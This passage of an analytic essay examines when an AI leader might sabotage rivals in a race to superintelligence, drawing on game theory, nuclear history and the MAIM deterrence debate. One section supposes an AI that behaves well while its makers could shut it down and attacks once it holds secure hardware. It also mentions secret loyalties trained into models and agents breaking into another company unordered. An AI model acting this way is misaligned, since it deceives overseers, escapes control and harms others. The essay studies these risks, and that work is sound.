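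In the simple model, this ignorance could lead to an attack on a harmless project. Suppose the linear leader thinks the follower's chance of catching up is equally likely to be 90 per cent or only 20 per cent, perhaps because its research has stalled. If the leader knew that the research had stalled, it would wait, because waiting would be worth 0.9 to it and attacking 0.81. Since it doesn't know, waiting is worth only about 0.73 on average, so it attacks. Half the time, it has started a dangerous conflict to stop a project that would probably have failed.

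The follower may not be able to correct the mistake. If it says that its project has stalled, the leader has no reason to believe it, because a follower close to success would say the same. A follower with strong defences has a different problem, because showing exactly how its network would survive sabotage also shows an attacker what to avoid. Fearon describes a similar problem in the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russia was almost certain that it would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan might have got better terms by convincing Russia of its strength. But Russia had no reason to believe mere announcements, and if Japan had explained its war plan, the plan would have been less likely to work.

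More information doesn't always prevent an attack. In Powell's reading of the 1930s, Britain was at first unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions that might have satisfied him. As it learned more, it grew more certain that he was an adversary it would rather fight than accommodate. A leader might also inspect a follower and find it closer to superintelligence than it had feared. Transparency is most useful when the follower is weaker or more cautious than it looks, or when the leader has already said what it will tolerate.

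### Bostrom's reasons for restraint

Even a leader who could win might hold back. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists several reasons why an actor with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it to form a singleton, a single power in control of the world: bounded or non-aggregative utility functions, decision rules that don't maximise, confusion and uncertainty, problems of internal coordination, and the costs of a takeover. The same reasons could keep a leader from sabotaging a rival, which is a smaller step.

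An agent with a bounded utility function can get only so much value from any outcome, however large. Most people value money somewhat like this. The nearly satisfied leader in the simple model waits because a share already gives it most of what it wants. Utility is non-aggregative if it doesn't simply add up with more resources or more people. A government that mainly wants its own citizens to live well may see little use in controlling the rest of the galaxy.

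A reader commenting on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, says that the United States in the early nuclear age would probably have refused a gamble with even odds of global supremacy or destruction. An AI with no aversion to risk and an interest in all the resources of the universe might take it.

But a limited goal doesn't guarantee limited behaviour. *Superintelligence 12*, which summarises a later chapter of the book, gives the example of an AI that only wants to make ten paperclips. Even after it seems to have made them, it can use more resources to become surer that there are ten. Similarly, a leader with modest aims could attack because a rival superintelligence is a risk to whatever the leader already has. A leader's attitude to resources also doesn't fully determine s. A government that would be happy with half the world's wealth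 might still give shared power a value of 0.3 if it thinks the other half would go to a tyrant.

Some leaders use a decision rule other than maximizing expected value. A leader might settle for anything good enough. If the linear leader regards 0.5 as good enough, it can wait and get 0.55, even though attacking would bring it 0.81. If it needs 0.6, it has to attack. Another leader might choose the option with the better worst case. In the simple model, that leader waits, because the worst result of waiting is a share of power and the worst result of attacking is war. This restraint disappears once the leader believes the follower might strike first, because waiting can then end in disaster too. A flat rule against attacking first would be a more reliable restraint, but only while the people who accept it stay in charge.

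Uncertainty can restrain a leader or push it to attack. The leader may hold back because it doubts that its sabotage will work or that it can control what happens afterwards. It may also distrust its own AI, which could have its own reasons for recommending an attack. But by Debs and Monteiro's argument, uncertainty about the rival's progress can just as easily encourage an attack. The effect depends on which uncertainty is greater. A superintelligent adviser would probably reduce doubts about how to carry out an attack sooner than doubts about a well-hidden project abroad, so the leader would have less reason to hold back.

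A group about to seize power has to worry about its own members. Bostrom says conspirators must fear infiltration from outside and overthrow by a smaller coalition of insiders. If seven executives use an AI to disable every rival, four of them might then use it to remove the other three. Anyone who expects to be among the three has good reason to warn the authorities first. This problem is less serious for ordinary sabotage, since delaying a competitor doesn't immediately give the conspirators control of the world to fight over. It also arises only if the plan needs several people.

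Bostrom thinks the human, moral, economic and political costs of a takeover deterred the United States from using its nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. However, an attack on a training run needn't kill anyone, and *My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that a superintelligence might make a bloodless change of regime possible. The nuclear comparison therefore probably overstates how much these costs would restrain a leader with subtler tools. The remaining costs depend heavily on whether the victim finds out and can retaliate.

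A very strong leader has another reason to wait. A different reader of KatjaGrace's post argues that a superintelligence with a large enough head start in hardware wouldn't have to stop a dangerous project before the project released its AI, because it could safely contain that AI later. Such a leader could monitor its rivals and step in only when one became a threat. If this is right, a leader with only a small advantage would be the most tempted to attack early.

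### A company as the leader

A company that breaks into a rival's computers commits a crime. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access, and the people who order it can go to prison. For an executive, prosecution or the loss of the company might be nearly as bad as a war, so w in the simple model should include those risks as well. A company that expects a 40 per cent chance of discovery and ruin would wait even if it valued resources linearly.

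Unlike Fearon's states, two companies in the same country also have a government that can enforce their agreements. If the follower promises to limit its training runs and breaks that promise, the leader can sue. This makes a preventive attack less attractive, though it helps little if the courts need two years and the takeoff lasts one. A company whose rival is abroad is in a position more like a state's.

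The home state may also take the company's assets. In a 2014 comment on KatjaGrace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that an economically dominant firm would be significantly more likely to have many of its assets confiscated by force than to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, which also requires a lot of equipment and personnel. In the post itself, he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He added in the comment that even a 1,000-fold rise in productivity would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

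Today's developers are much larger than the team Christiano imagined. A company that spends 50 billion dollars a year would need only a 200-fold rise to reach the same output. Another reader objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can control a small, well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Sabotage requires even less, since a company with three serious competitors has to disable only three projects. Christiano's argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a company could keep world power than to doubt that it could delay a rival. The argument still gives the company cause to be careful, because the government would have a good excuse to take over if it discovered the sabotage.

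Staff are another check on a leader. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Centre for AI Strategy, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that hundreds of people help develop a frontier model and might notice and report any attempt to make it serve one group. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* also expects company insiders (the leadership, the alignment team, and ordinary employees willing to complain or revolt) to matter, since a very fast takeoff leaves little time for legislation or public campaigns.

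Davidson worries that AI could replace these people. If obedient systems do all the technical work, one person at the top can give the orders without any employee needing to know. He estimates that a leader who secretly diverted 1 per cent of the company's computing power might have the equivalent of a million very able people planning a seizure of power. The same hidden workforce could plan sabotage. Staff could therefore lose their ability to stop an attack at about the time the company becomes able to carry one out effectively. Davidson says companies could reduce the danger by automating teams separately under human supervision, and by telling more people inside and outside the company what their systems can do.

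Even an unintended intrusion can set a developer back. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone at the company ordering it, and OpenAI then paused training for two weeks, about a twelfth of a six-month lead. A deliberate attack would presumably do more harm to the developer, which would have to deal with prosecutors and furious staff as well as weak security. But OpenAI chose to pause, so the pause reflects its caution as much as any penalty.

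An American company must also consider the government's power to stop its business. In June, a government order over a suspected flaw led Anthropic to disable its strongest models. Officials could do at least as much to a company they caught attacking another American firm. They might be more forgiving if the victim were Chinese, and could even ask the company to continue in secret. The government would then decide whether to attack, and the company would do the technical work.

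### A government as the leader

A government can attack with much less fear of the law than a company can. It has intelligence services whose job includes breaking into foreign networks, and it can make their work secret and legal at home. No higher authority can confiscate its AI. But the victim's government may see the sabotage as an attack by a state and respond accordingly, so the risk of war is higher than for a company acting alone.

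Allies complicate the decision. The leader may depend on them for chips, bases or intelligence, and some may have AI projects of their own. An ally that learns that Washington has disabled a Chinese project might wonder what would happen to its own project if it neared superintelligence. Attacking only hostile states can somewhat reassure allies, but not if the leader's stated aim is to remain the only one with superintelligence.

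Voters may restrain a government too, especially if they expect retaliation. But they can only object to what they know about, which gives officials a reason to prefer covert methods. Domestic politics can also encourage an attack. Powell analyses a state with two factions, where winning a war makes the faction in power more likely to stay there. That faction may then prefer to fight even though a peaceful settlement would be better for the country.

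For example, suppose the ruling party has a 50 per cent chance of keeping power in peacetime and an 80 per cent chance after a victory. The state has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, and whichever party is out of power gets 20 per cent of the state's resources. By Powell's formula, the ruling party and the foreign state can then agree on a settlement only if war would destroy more than about 24 per cent of what is at stake. Without the party's private interest, they could agree on one however little war would destroy. A president facing a difficult election might likewise expect destroying a rival's AI project to help him stay in power, although the public could reward him for a covert attack only if it knew about it.

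The argument about credible promises applies most fully to governments, because no court can enforce their agreements. Yet some governments have had the chance to attack a rival's nuclear programme and decided not to.

### An AI system as the leader

An AI acting for itself doesn't answer to voters or shareholders and has no career to lose. Bostrom expects it to be more willing than people to use a decisive strategic advantage to form a singleton, partly because it needn't fear internal factions. If the value it places on resources grows linearly with their amount, it resembles the linear leader in the simple model. Shared power could be worth even less than 0.5 to it, since a second superintelligence under human control might help people discover what the first is doing and switch it off.

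The AI could still have good reasons to wait. At first, it would run on its makers' hardware, and they might shut it down if an attack drew attention to its intentions. Its worst outcome would therefore be discovery rather than war. The simple model suggests that it would hold back while discovery was likely and attack once it had secure hardware elsewhere. Observers would see only good behaviour until then, so a long period of restraint would be weak evidence that the AI was satisfied with its position.

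An AI that serves a company or government might refuse an order to attack. If its training had made it unwilling to disable other countries' projects, its owners would need a different system or human hackers to do the job. But how reliably it refuses depends on the people who control its training. Davidson warns that someone could give an AI a secret loyalty, so that it appears to respect the law but really serves one person. It could pass that loyalty on to the systems it helps to build. Other countries would therefore need to examine the model and how its developer trained it before they could trust it to refuse.

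Two AI systems might be better able than two governments to commit to a treaty. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* asks whether AIs could agree to edit each other's weights so that both would want to comply. A follower whose goals had really changed in this way wouldn't be tempted to break its word after it caught up, so the leader would have much less to gain from attacking. The leader would still need proof that the follower was running the edited system, with no unedited copy in another data centre.

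## What states did when they could stop a rival's nuclear programme

The history of nuclear weapons is the best evidence of how states treat a rival that is about to catch up. Since 1945, governments have often considered attacking another country's nuclear programme. In peacetime they have usually held back, and experts still disagree about how much the attacks that did happen delayed the programmes.

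### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The United States was the only nuclear power for just over four years, but it had few bombs for most of that time. The government kept the number secret for decades. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Federation of American Scientists, 2013) dates the first official release of figures for these years to 1993. The table below uses the Department of Energy's (1993) figures and average yields calculated from them. *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* (Gartner) gives higher numbers, but they grow in much the same way.

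| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Total yield, kilotons | Average yield, kilotons | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 20 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 20 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 20 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 25 | 235 |

The United States could not have used even this many bombs at short notice. In spring 1947, it probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled, and a team of several dozen people needed about two days to assemble one. At the start of 1948, the Air Force had only around 30 aircraft that could carry the bombs. They were propeller-driven B-29s, slow compared with the new jet fighters.

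Military planners doubted that they could win a war this way. In May 1949, a committee under Air Force general Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, which was more than either series gives for 1948. If the bombers got through, the committee expected about 2.7 million deaths and a 30 to 40 per cent fall in Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and it thought Soviet armies could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe.

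An attack on the Soviet bomb programme alone would have needed fewer bombs, but American intelligence knew little about where the important plants were. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought that the Soviet Union would most probably get the bomb in mid-1953.

### Calls for an ultimatum, and the Baruch Plan

Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the country were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the capacity to make atomic weapons of any country that was not a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to accept international control of atomic energy. He expected Moscow to give way, but later accepted that nobody should make such a threat without being ready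 to carry it out.

Russell could not have known how many bombs the United States had to back the threat. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon complained that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred.

The mathematician John von Neumann was more impatient than Russell. According to *Life* magazine, he said in 1950 that if others proposed bombing the Soviet Union tomorrow, he would ask why not today. The American monopoly was over by then, and the Soviet Union had a few bombs.

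The American government proposed instead to give up its monopoly, on certain conditions. On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining, and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

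Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with countries banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones before working out the controls. Moscow also objected to the inspections and insisted on keeping its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further.

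Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its plants and halt its programme while the United States still had bombs and could change its mind. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could check that the Soviet Union had stopped. This is close to Fearon's problem of unenforceable promises. But a better timetable might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and probably would not have traded it for any American promise. A company or government that offered to put its superintelligence under international control would face the same question of when to hand it over.

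### Why Truman's government did not attack

The stockpile figures suggest that, at least until 1948, an American attack probably would not have worked, which is a simpler explanation for American restraint than the costs Bostrom lists. Stalin also does not seem to have felt at the mercy of the American bomb. He blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, and Truman responded by supplying the city from the air.

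A shortage of bombs explains American restraint less well in later years. By 1950 the United States had 299 bombs, according to the Department of Energy, and the Soviet Union had perhaps five. That September, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to. Truman said publicly that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

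NSC-68, a secret US policy review of April 1950, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union on practical and moral grounds. It argued that atomic bombing alone would neither make the Soviet leaders surrender nor stop them from dominating most of Eurasia, and that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. Since both reasons favoured restraint, it is hard to tell whether the moral one alone would have been enough.

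### China's programme, 1963 to 1969

President Kennedy had far more bombs to use against China than Truman had against the Soviet Union. The American stockpile was approaching its 1967 peak of 31,255 warheads, and China had none. According to the National Security Archive (2001), Kennedy and his top advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites or sending covert paramilitary teams against them, and American officials discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials. Fuhrmann adds in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the options included tactical nuclear weapons.

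According to Origins, a history magazine at Ohio State University, President Kennedy also had his national security adviser and a close relative ask the Soviet ambassador in 1963 whether the Soviet Union would tolerate it if American bombers destroyed China's nuclear installations. The Soviet Union showed no interest in helping, and historians disagree about how seriously Kennedy wanted a strike.

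The United States held back partly because a Chinese bomb came to look tolerable. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) describes a study which concluded that a Chinese bomb need not restrict American responses to aggression in Asia, and that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would leave the United States with its basic advantage. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably. Fuhrmann also points to the expected military consequences of an attack as a reason for restraint. In September 1964, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October. As far as anyone can tell, American policy did not delay the test at all.

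An American strike on China's nuclear programme might have failed anyway, because the United States could have bombed the wrong plant. American analysts expected China to use plutonium in its bomb, and learned from the fallout of the test that it had used enriched uranium.

The Chinese case is better evidence of restraint than the years of American monopoly, because by then the United States had plenty of bombs and China could not retaliate with its own. But American officials expected to keep a huge advantage after China's test, so in the simple model of the previous section, shared power was worth almost as much to them as a monopoly. It would be worth less to a leader that expected a second superintelligence to overtake its own.

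The Soviet Union considered attacking China five years later, after the two countries' troops fought on their border in March 1969. The Soviet Union was much stronger, but China now had a small nuclear force. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. Fuhrmann writes that Moscow seriously considered one, although some historians suspect that it mainly wanted to frighten China into negotiating. China agreed to border talks that October. The Soviet Union never attacked, so its only gain came from the threat. An attack could have led to a long war with an enormous country that might have kept a few usable bombs, and Washington had made clear that it disapproved.

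### Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria

Israel has acted most readily against rivals' nuclear programmes. It had a much stronger air force than Iraq or Syria, and most experts believe it already had nuclear weapons when it attacked the two countries.

Israel tried covert methods against Iraq first. Reiter writes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that Israeli agents set off explosions at a French factory in April 1979, damaging the reactor cores that France was about to send to Iraq. Israeli agents may also have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq's nuclear programme. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s took less than two minutes to destroy the larger French-supplied reactor at Osiraq, near Baghdad, which had not yet begun operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs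 and that Israel would have been lost.

Ehud Barak, who later became Israel's prime minister, estimated that the attack set Iraq back by as much as 15 years. Reiter thinks it caused no substantial delay, partly because the reactor was a poor source of plutonium. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. The Iraqis hoped to produce about 2 kilograms a year, while outside estimates ranged from 1 (the CIA) to 8 (the Israelis). Iraq would also have struggled to take the plutonium unnoticed, because French technicians were always at the site and getting enough for one bomb would have required some 1,200 movements of heavy radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. If France had noticed, it could have stopped supplying fuel.

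The attack may even have hastened Iraq's weapons effort. Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from prison and told him to build a bomb in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the loss of the reactor while Iraq worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more, and Jafar expected enough material for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

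In what Reiter considers the best defence of the attack, Jeremy Tamsett stresses that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. He argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult. Reiter replies that inspections would have blocked the plutonium route anyway, and that Iraq had not solved the problems of bomb design, which it would have faced with either material.

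Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, draws on newer Iraqi sources and partly agrees with both. She finds that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. A decade later, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability despite gross inefficiency. Her account seems the most convincing, since it explains both the huge expansion after 1981 and the lack of a bomb in 1991. The Gulf War then interrupted the programme, so we can only guess how far the attack set Iraq back overall.

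In 2007, Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but expected a severe backlash if America bombed a sovereign country without warning or public justification. Israel destroyed the reactor itself that September. A strike on a working reactor could spread radioactive material, so Israel had a deadline. The Israeli research institute INSS (2018) writes that an attacker has to act before the reactor starts operating, long before the target could have a weapon.

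Syria did not retaliate after Israel bombed its reactor, and few foreign leaders complained. Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian president to ignore. Syria is not known to have built another reactor, so the setback may have been permanent, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have disrupted any attempt to rebuild. Syria also depended on one site and a foreign supplier, so a single raid could stop its programme.

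### Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel almost certainly made the Stuxnet worm to slow Iran's uranium enrichment without starting a war. American officials also hoped it would persuade Israel not to bomb Iran. The worm changed the speed of centrifuges at the Natanz plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges before outside researchers discovered it in June 2010.

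Officials in the Obama administration estimated that the sabotage set Iran's nuclear programme back by 18 months to two years. Some outside analysts thought the delay was much smaller, because Iran replaced the centrifuges within months and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Iran did not respond with force, though American officials later blamed it for cyberattacks on US banks.

In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked Iran openly. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and American aircraft hit the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Israel had less reason to fear retaliation because it had damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally, the year before. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, but the war ended after 12 days. Early American estimates of how far the attacks had set back Iran's nuclear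 programme ranged from a few months, in a leaked military intelligence assessment, to about two years, according to the Pentagon.

The two countries went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports further hits on nuclear facilities. President Trump has long said the aim was to prevent an Iranian bomb, though most experts thought Iran was years away from one. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio has given other reasons, including the need to act before Israel attacked and Iran retaliated against Americans. This time Iran's retaliation included the drone attacks on Gulf data centres described earlier. The intense fighting wound down in April, but JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material*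 (2026) reports new exchanges of fire in the Gulf on 17 and 18 November.

The setback to Iran's programme is already longer than the lowest estimates. On 27 October, Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025. But inspectors, who used to visit Iranian sites almost daily, have since visited only the Bushehr power plant. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that they cannot verify the location of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is a short technical step from the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. They also do not know the exact location of one of Iran's enrichment plants, at Isfahan.

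The attacks have also strengthened the argument inside Iran for building a bomb. On 12 November, the Assembly of Experts, a senior clerical body, urged the leadership to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to The Insider's *Иран отказался обсуждать с МАГАТЭ возвращение инспекторов, пока США угрожают новыми ударами*. More clerics and officials want to drop the promise not to build nuclear weapons. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that Iran will not readmit inspectors while under threat of attack. No public evidence shows that Iran has decided to make a bomb, but the attackers now know less about its programme than they did before June 2025.

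*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that after an attack, a country with little nuclear industry may find rebuilding too costly and give up, while one that can already produce bomb material knows how to rebuild and may speed up. A rival developer months away from superintelligence would resemble the more advanced country, because its researchers would still know how to build the system and the attack would give them a strong reason to finish. But its chips might be harder to replace than Iran's centrifuges were after Stuxnet.

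### What Fuhrmann and Kreps found

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) counted every known attack between 1941 and 2000 on nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons, and every known case in which a state seriously considered one. They counted consideration as serious if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised a strike that never took place, argued for one in private, or asked another country for help. They then tested which features of the potential attacker and its target made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely.

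Most of the attacks took place during wars that had already begun. Allied forces repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, and a large air raid in November 1943 delayed production by a few months. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. American aircraft hit many Iraqi sites in 1991 but missed others because nobody in Washington knew about them. India and the United States also came close to attacking. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, and the United States considered bombing North Korea in 1994.

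States were more likely to attack a rival's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic, or when their foreign policy interests conflicted. All three make a rival's bomb seem more threatening. The estimated effect of earlier conflict was nearly three times its standard error, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Fox and colleagues got the same result in 2020 when they reran the analysis with Fuhrmann and Kreps' data and code. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the pattern holds for new cases.

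Iran has since provided a partial test. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack less likely than the media implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran. Israel and Iran fired missiles directly at each other in 2024, a year before the first strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, so the sequence fits their theory. Fuhrmann and Kreps also doubted that an attack would work, since Iran had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones, and had the expertise to rebuild quickly. They seem to have been right that finding everything is hard, but Iran has not visibly rebuilt.

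The 2010 study also found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred states from attacking. This is worrying for AI because it suggests that a leader who feels threatened enough will attack despite severe consequences. But the study groups attacks with serious consideration of them, so a government that plans a strike and then drops it for fear of war still counts as willing to consider one. Fuhrmann's own survey includes several such cases. India feared condemnation if it bombed Pakistan, and American officials judged the military consequences of attacking China and North Korea too severe. Fear of retaliation may therefore stop some governments from attacking, even if it does little to stop them from making plans. The targets in the study also had no nuclear weapons, so it provides little evidence about how an attacker would act if it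 expected nuclear retaliation.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The United States needed four years to go from 2 bombs to 170. A company that has trained a superintelligence can copy the weights at once and run as many copies as its chips allow. It might be able to use its monopoly within weeks, while Truman's government had to wait for factories to make more bombs. Copying also makes the monopoly easier to lose than the nuclear one, since a spy who stole the weights would have the whole system and could copy it too.

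AI could still change the balance of power more slowly than nuclear weapons did. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, have taken years or decades to spread through an economy. If AI spreads as slowly, a new superintelligence might give its owner little military advantage for some time, and rivals would have longer to respond.

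In every case above, one state considered attacking another, but the rivals in AI may be two companies under the same government. That government wouldn't need to bomb a data centre, because it could send officials with a court order. The Modern War Institute also notes that much recent progress has come from models that developers release openly, whereas the scientists of the Manhattan Project worked in isolation under state control. A leader can't stop followers by attacking one laboratory if many others can build on the same published model.

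Progress in AI is also harder to detect than progress on a nuclear weapon. Paper filters on American and British aircraft caught radioactive dust from the first Soviet test, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the monopoly had ended. The Modern War Institute expects no equivalent signal when somebody first deploys a superintelligence, so a leader might learn too late that a follower has caught up. The CIA was wrong by almost four years about the Soviet programme, which needed mines, reactors and a test explosion, and it would probably find an algorithm even harder to track.

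The nuclear comparison may be least reliable on retaliation. The United States could not have prevented a Soviet invasion of Western Europe in 1949, and no nuclear power since has been confident of destroying all of a major rival's weapons in one strike. A superintelligence might find the submarines and mobile missiles that make retaliation possible, or disable the systems that control them. The Modern War Institute considers this possibility but expects AI to help states hide weapons, for instance with underwater drones that imitate submarines, as well as find them. If it is wrong, a leader in AI could attack without the fear of retaliation that restrained Moscow in 1969.

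## How rivals could strike first or strike back

Waiting is riskier for a follower than for the leader, because the follower may end up facing a superintelligence with nothing comparable of its own. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage from AI to undermine another country's survival. Foreign governments could come to fear trampling even while nobody knows whether such an advantage is technically possible.

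A country far behind the leader may be more dangerous than one six months behind, which can still hope to catch up. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's project or stealing its models. A rival company may have similar fears for its business, but most writing on the subject is about states.

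### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for a standoff in which any state that tries to gain sole control of advanced AI must expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. They think the great powers are already in this standoff, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, however, a state disables a rival's project because it sees the project itself as a threat, not in retaliation for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

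Hendrycks and colleagues believe that attacking an AI project is much easier than defending one. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and push the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. An underground site would also be hard to cool, and very hard to expand if the project needed ten times as many chips. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction or recruit insiders. If they couldn't reach the project, they could threaten something else its owner valued.

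They describe a ladder of increasingly severe attacks:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, hacking employees' devices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattacks | Disabling data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attacks | Striking data centres or their power plants |
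| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening assets unrelated to AI |

A state would start with the milder methods near the top of the table and move down only if those failed. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

They also propose ways to keep the standoff stable. States should tell each other which steps they are prepared to take, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. They should develop better cyberweapons so that they don't have to use missiles, and build data centres far from cities. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. An AI inspector might one day read a developer's code and report whether the developer was following the rules, without revealing any secrets.

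Under one unusual proposal, states would agree not to protect their AI projects too well. It follows the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable. The resulting standoff is meant to last only until states can agree on something safer.

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), analyse a similar scenario called Threat of Sabotage. Its stability depends on how well rivals can see and sabotage each other's projects, and on the breakout time, the time a country would need to advance secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI. If a rival needs four months to detect a breakout and two to stop it, the breakout time has to be longer than six months. Countries could lengthen it by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as naval powers scrapped warships after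 a 1922 treaty. Barnett and Scher would like this to lead to an "Off Switch", an internationally agreed ability to halt dangerous AI development. They rate the risk of war in their scenario as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium, since two countries that no longer feared each other might still rush to build superintelligence for profit.

The argument over MAIM isn't settled. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) still refers readers to both defenders and critics of MAIM.

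### Rivals may not see enough

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM requires states to observe each other's progress far better than they can. A new algorithm, which satellites can't detect, may matter as much as more chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a strong model that cost much less than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts, at many laboratories at once. Spying more intensively could provoke a rival, because the same spies who measure its progress can steal its methods.

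A government can therefore miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. Suppose it considers domination by a rival three times as bad as the conflict an attack would start, and is sure the attack would work. It then does better to attack whenever it thinks the chance of an imminent breakthrough is above one in three. Even if its estimates are accurate, about two in three of the attacks it launches near that threshold will hit a project that was not about to succeed.

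Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that MAIM improves matters because a state that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors in. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that this is circular, because a state would have to threaten an attack over activity it can't monitor until it wins the inspections. It could threaten unrelated assets instead, but that would be closer to blackmail, which governments tend to resist.

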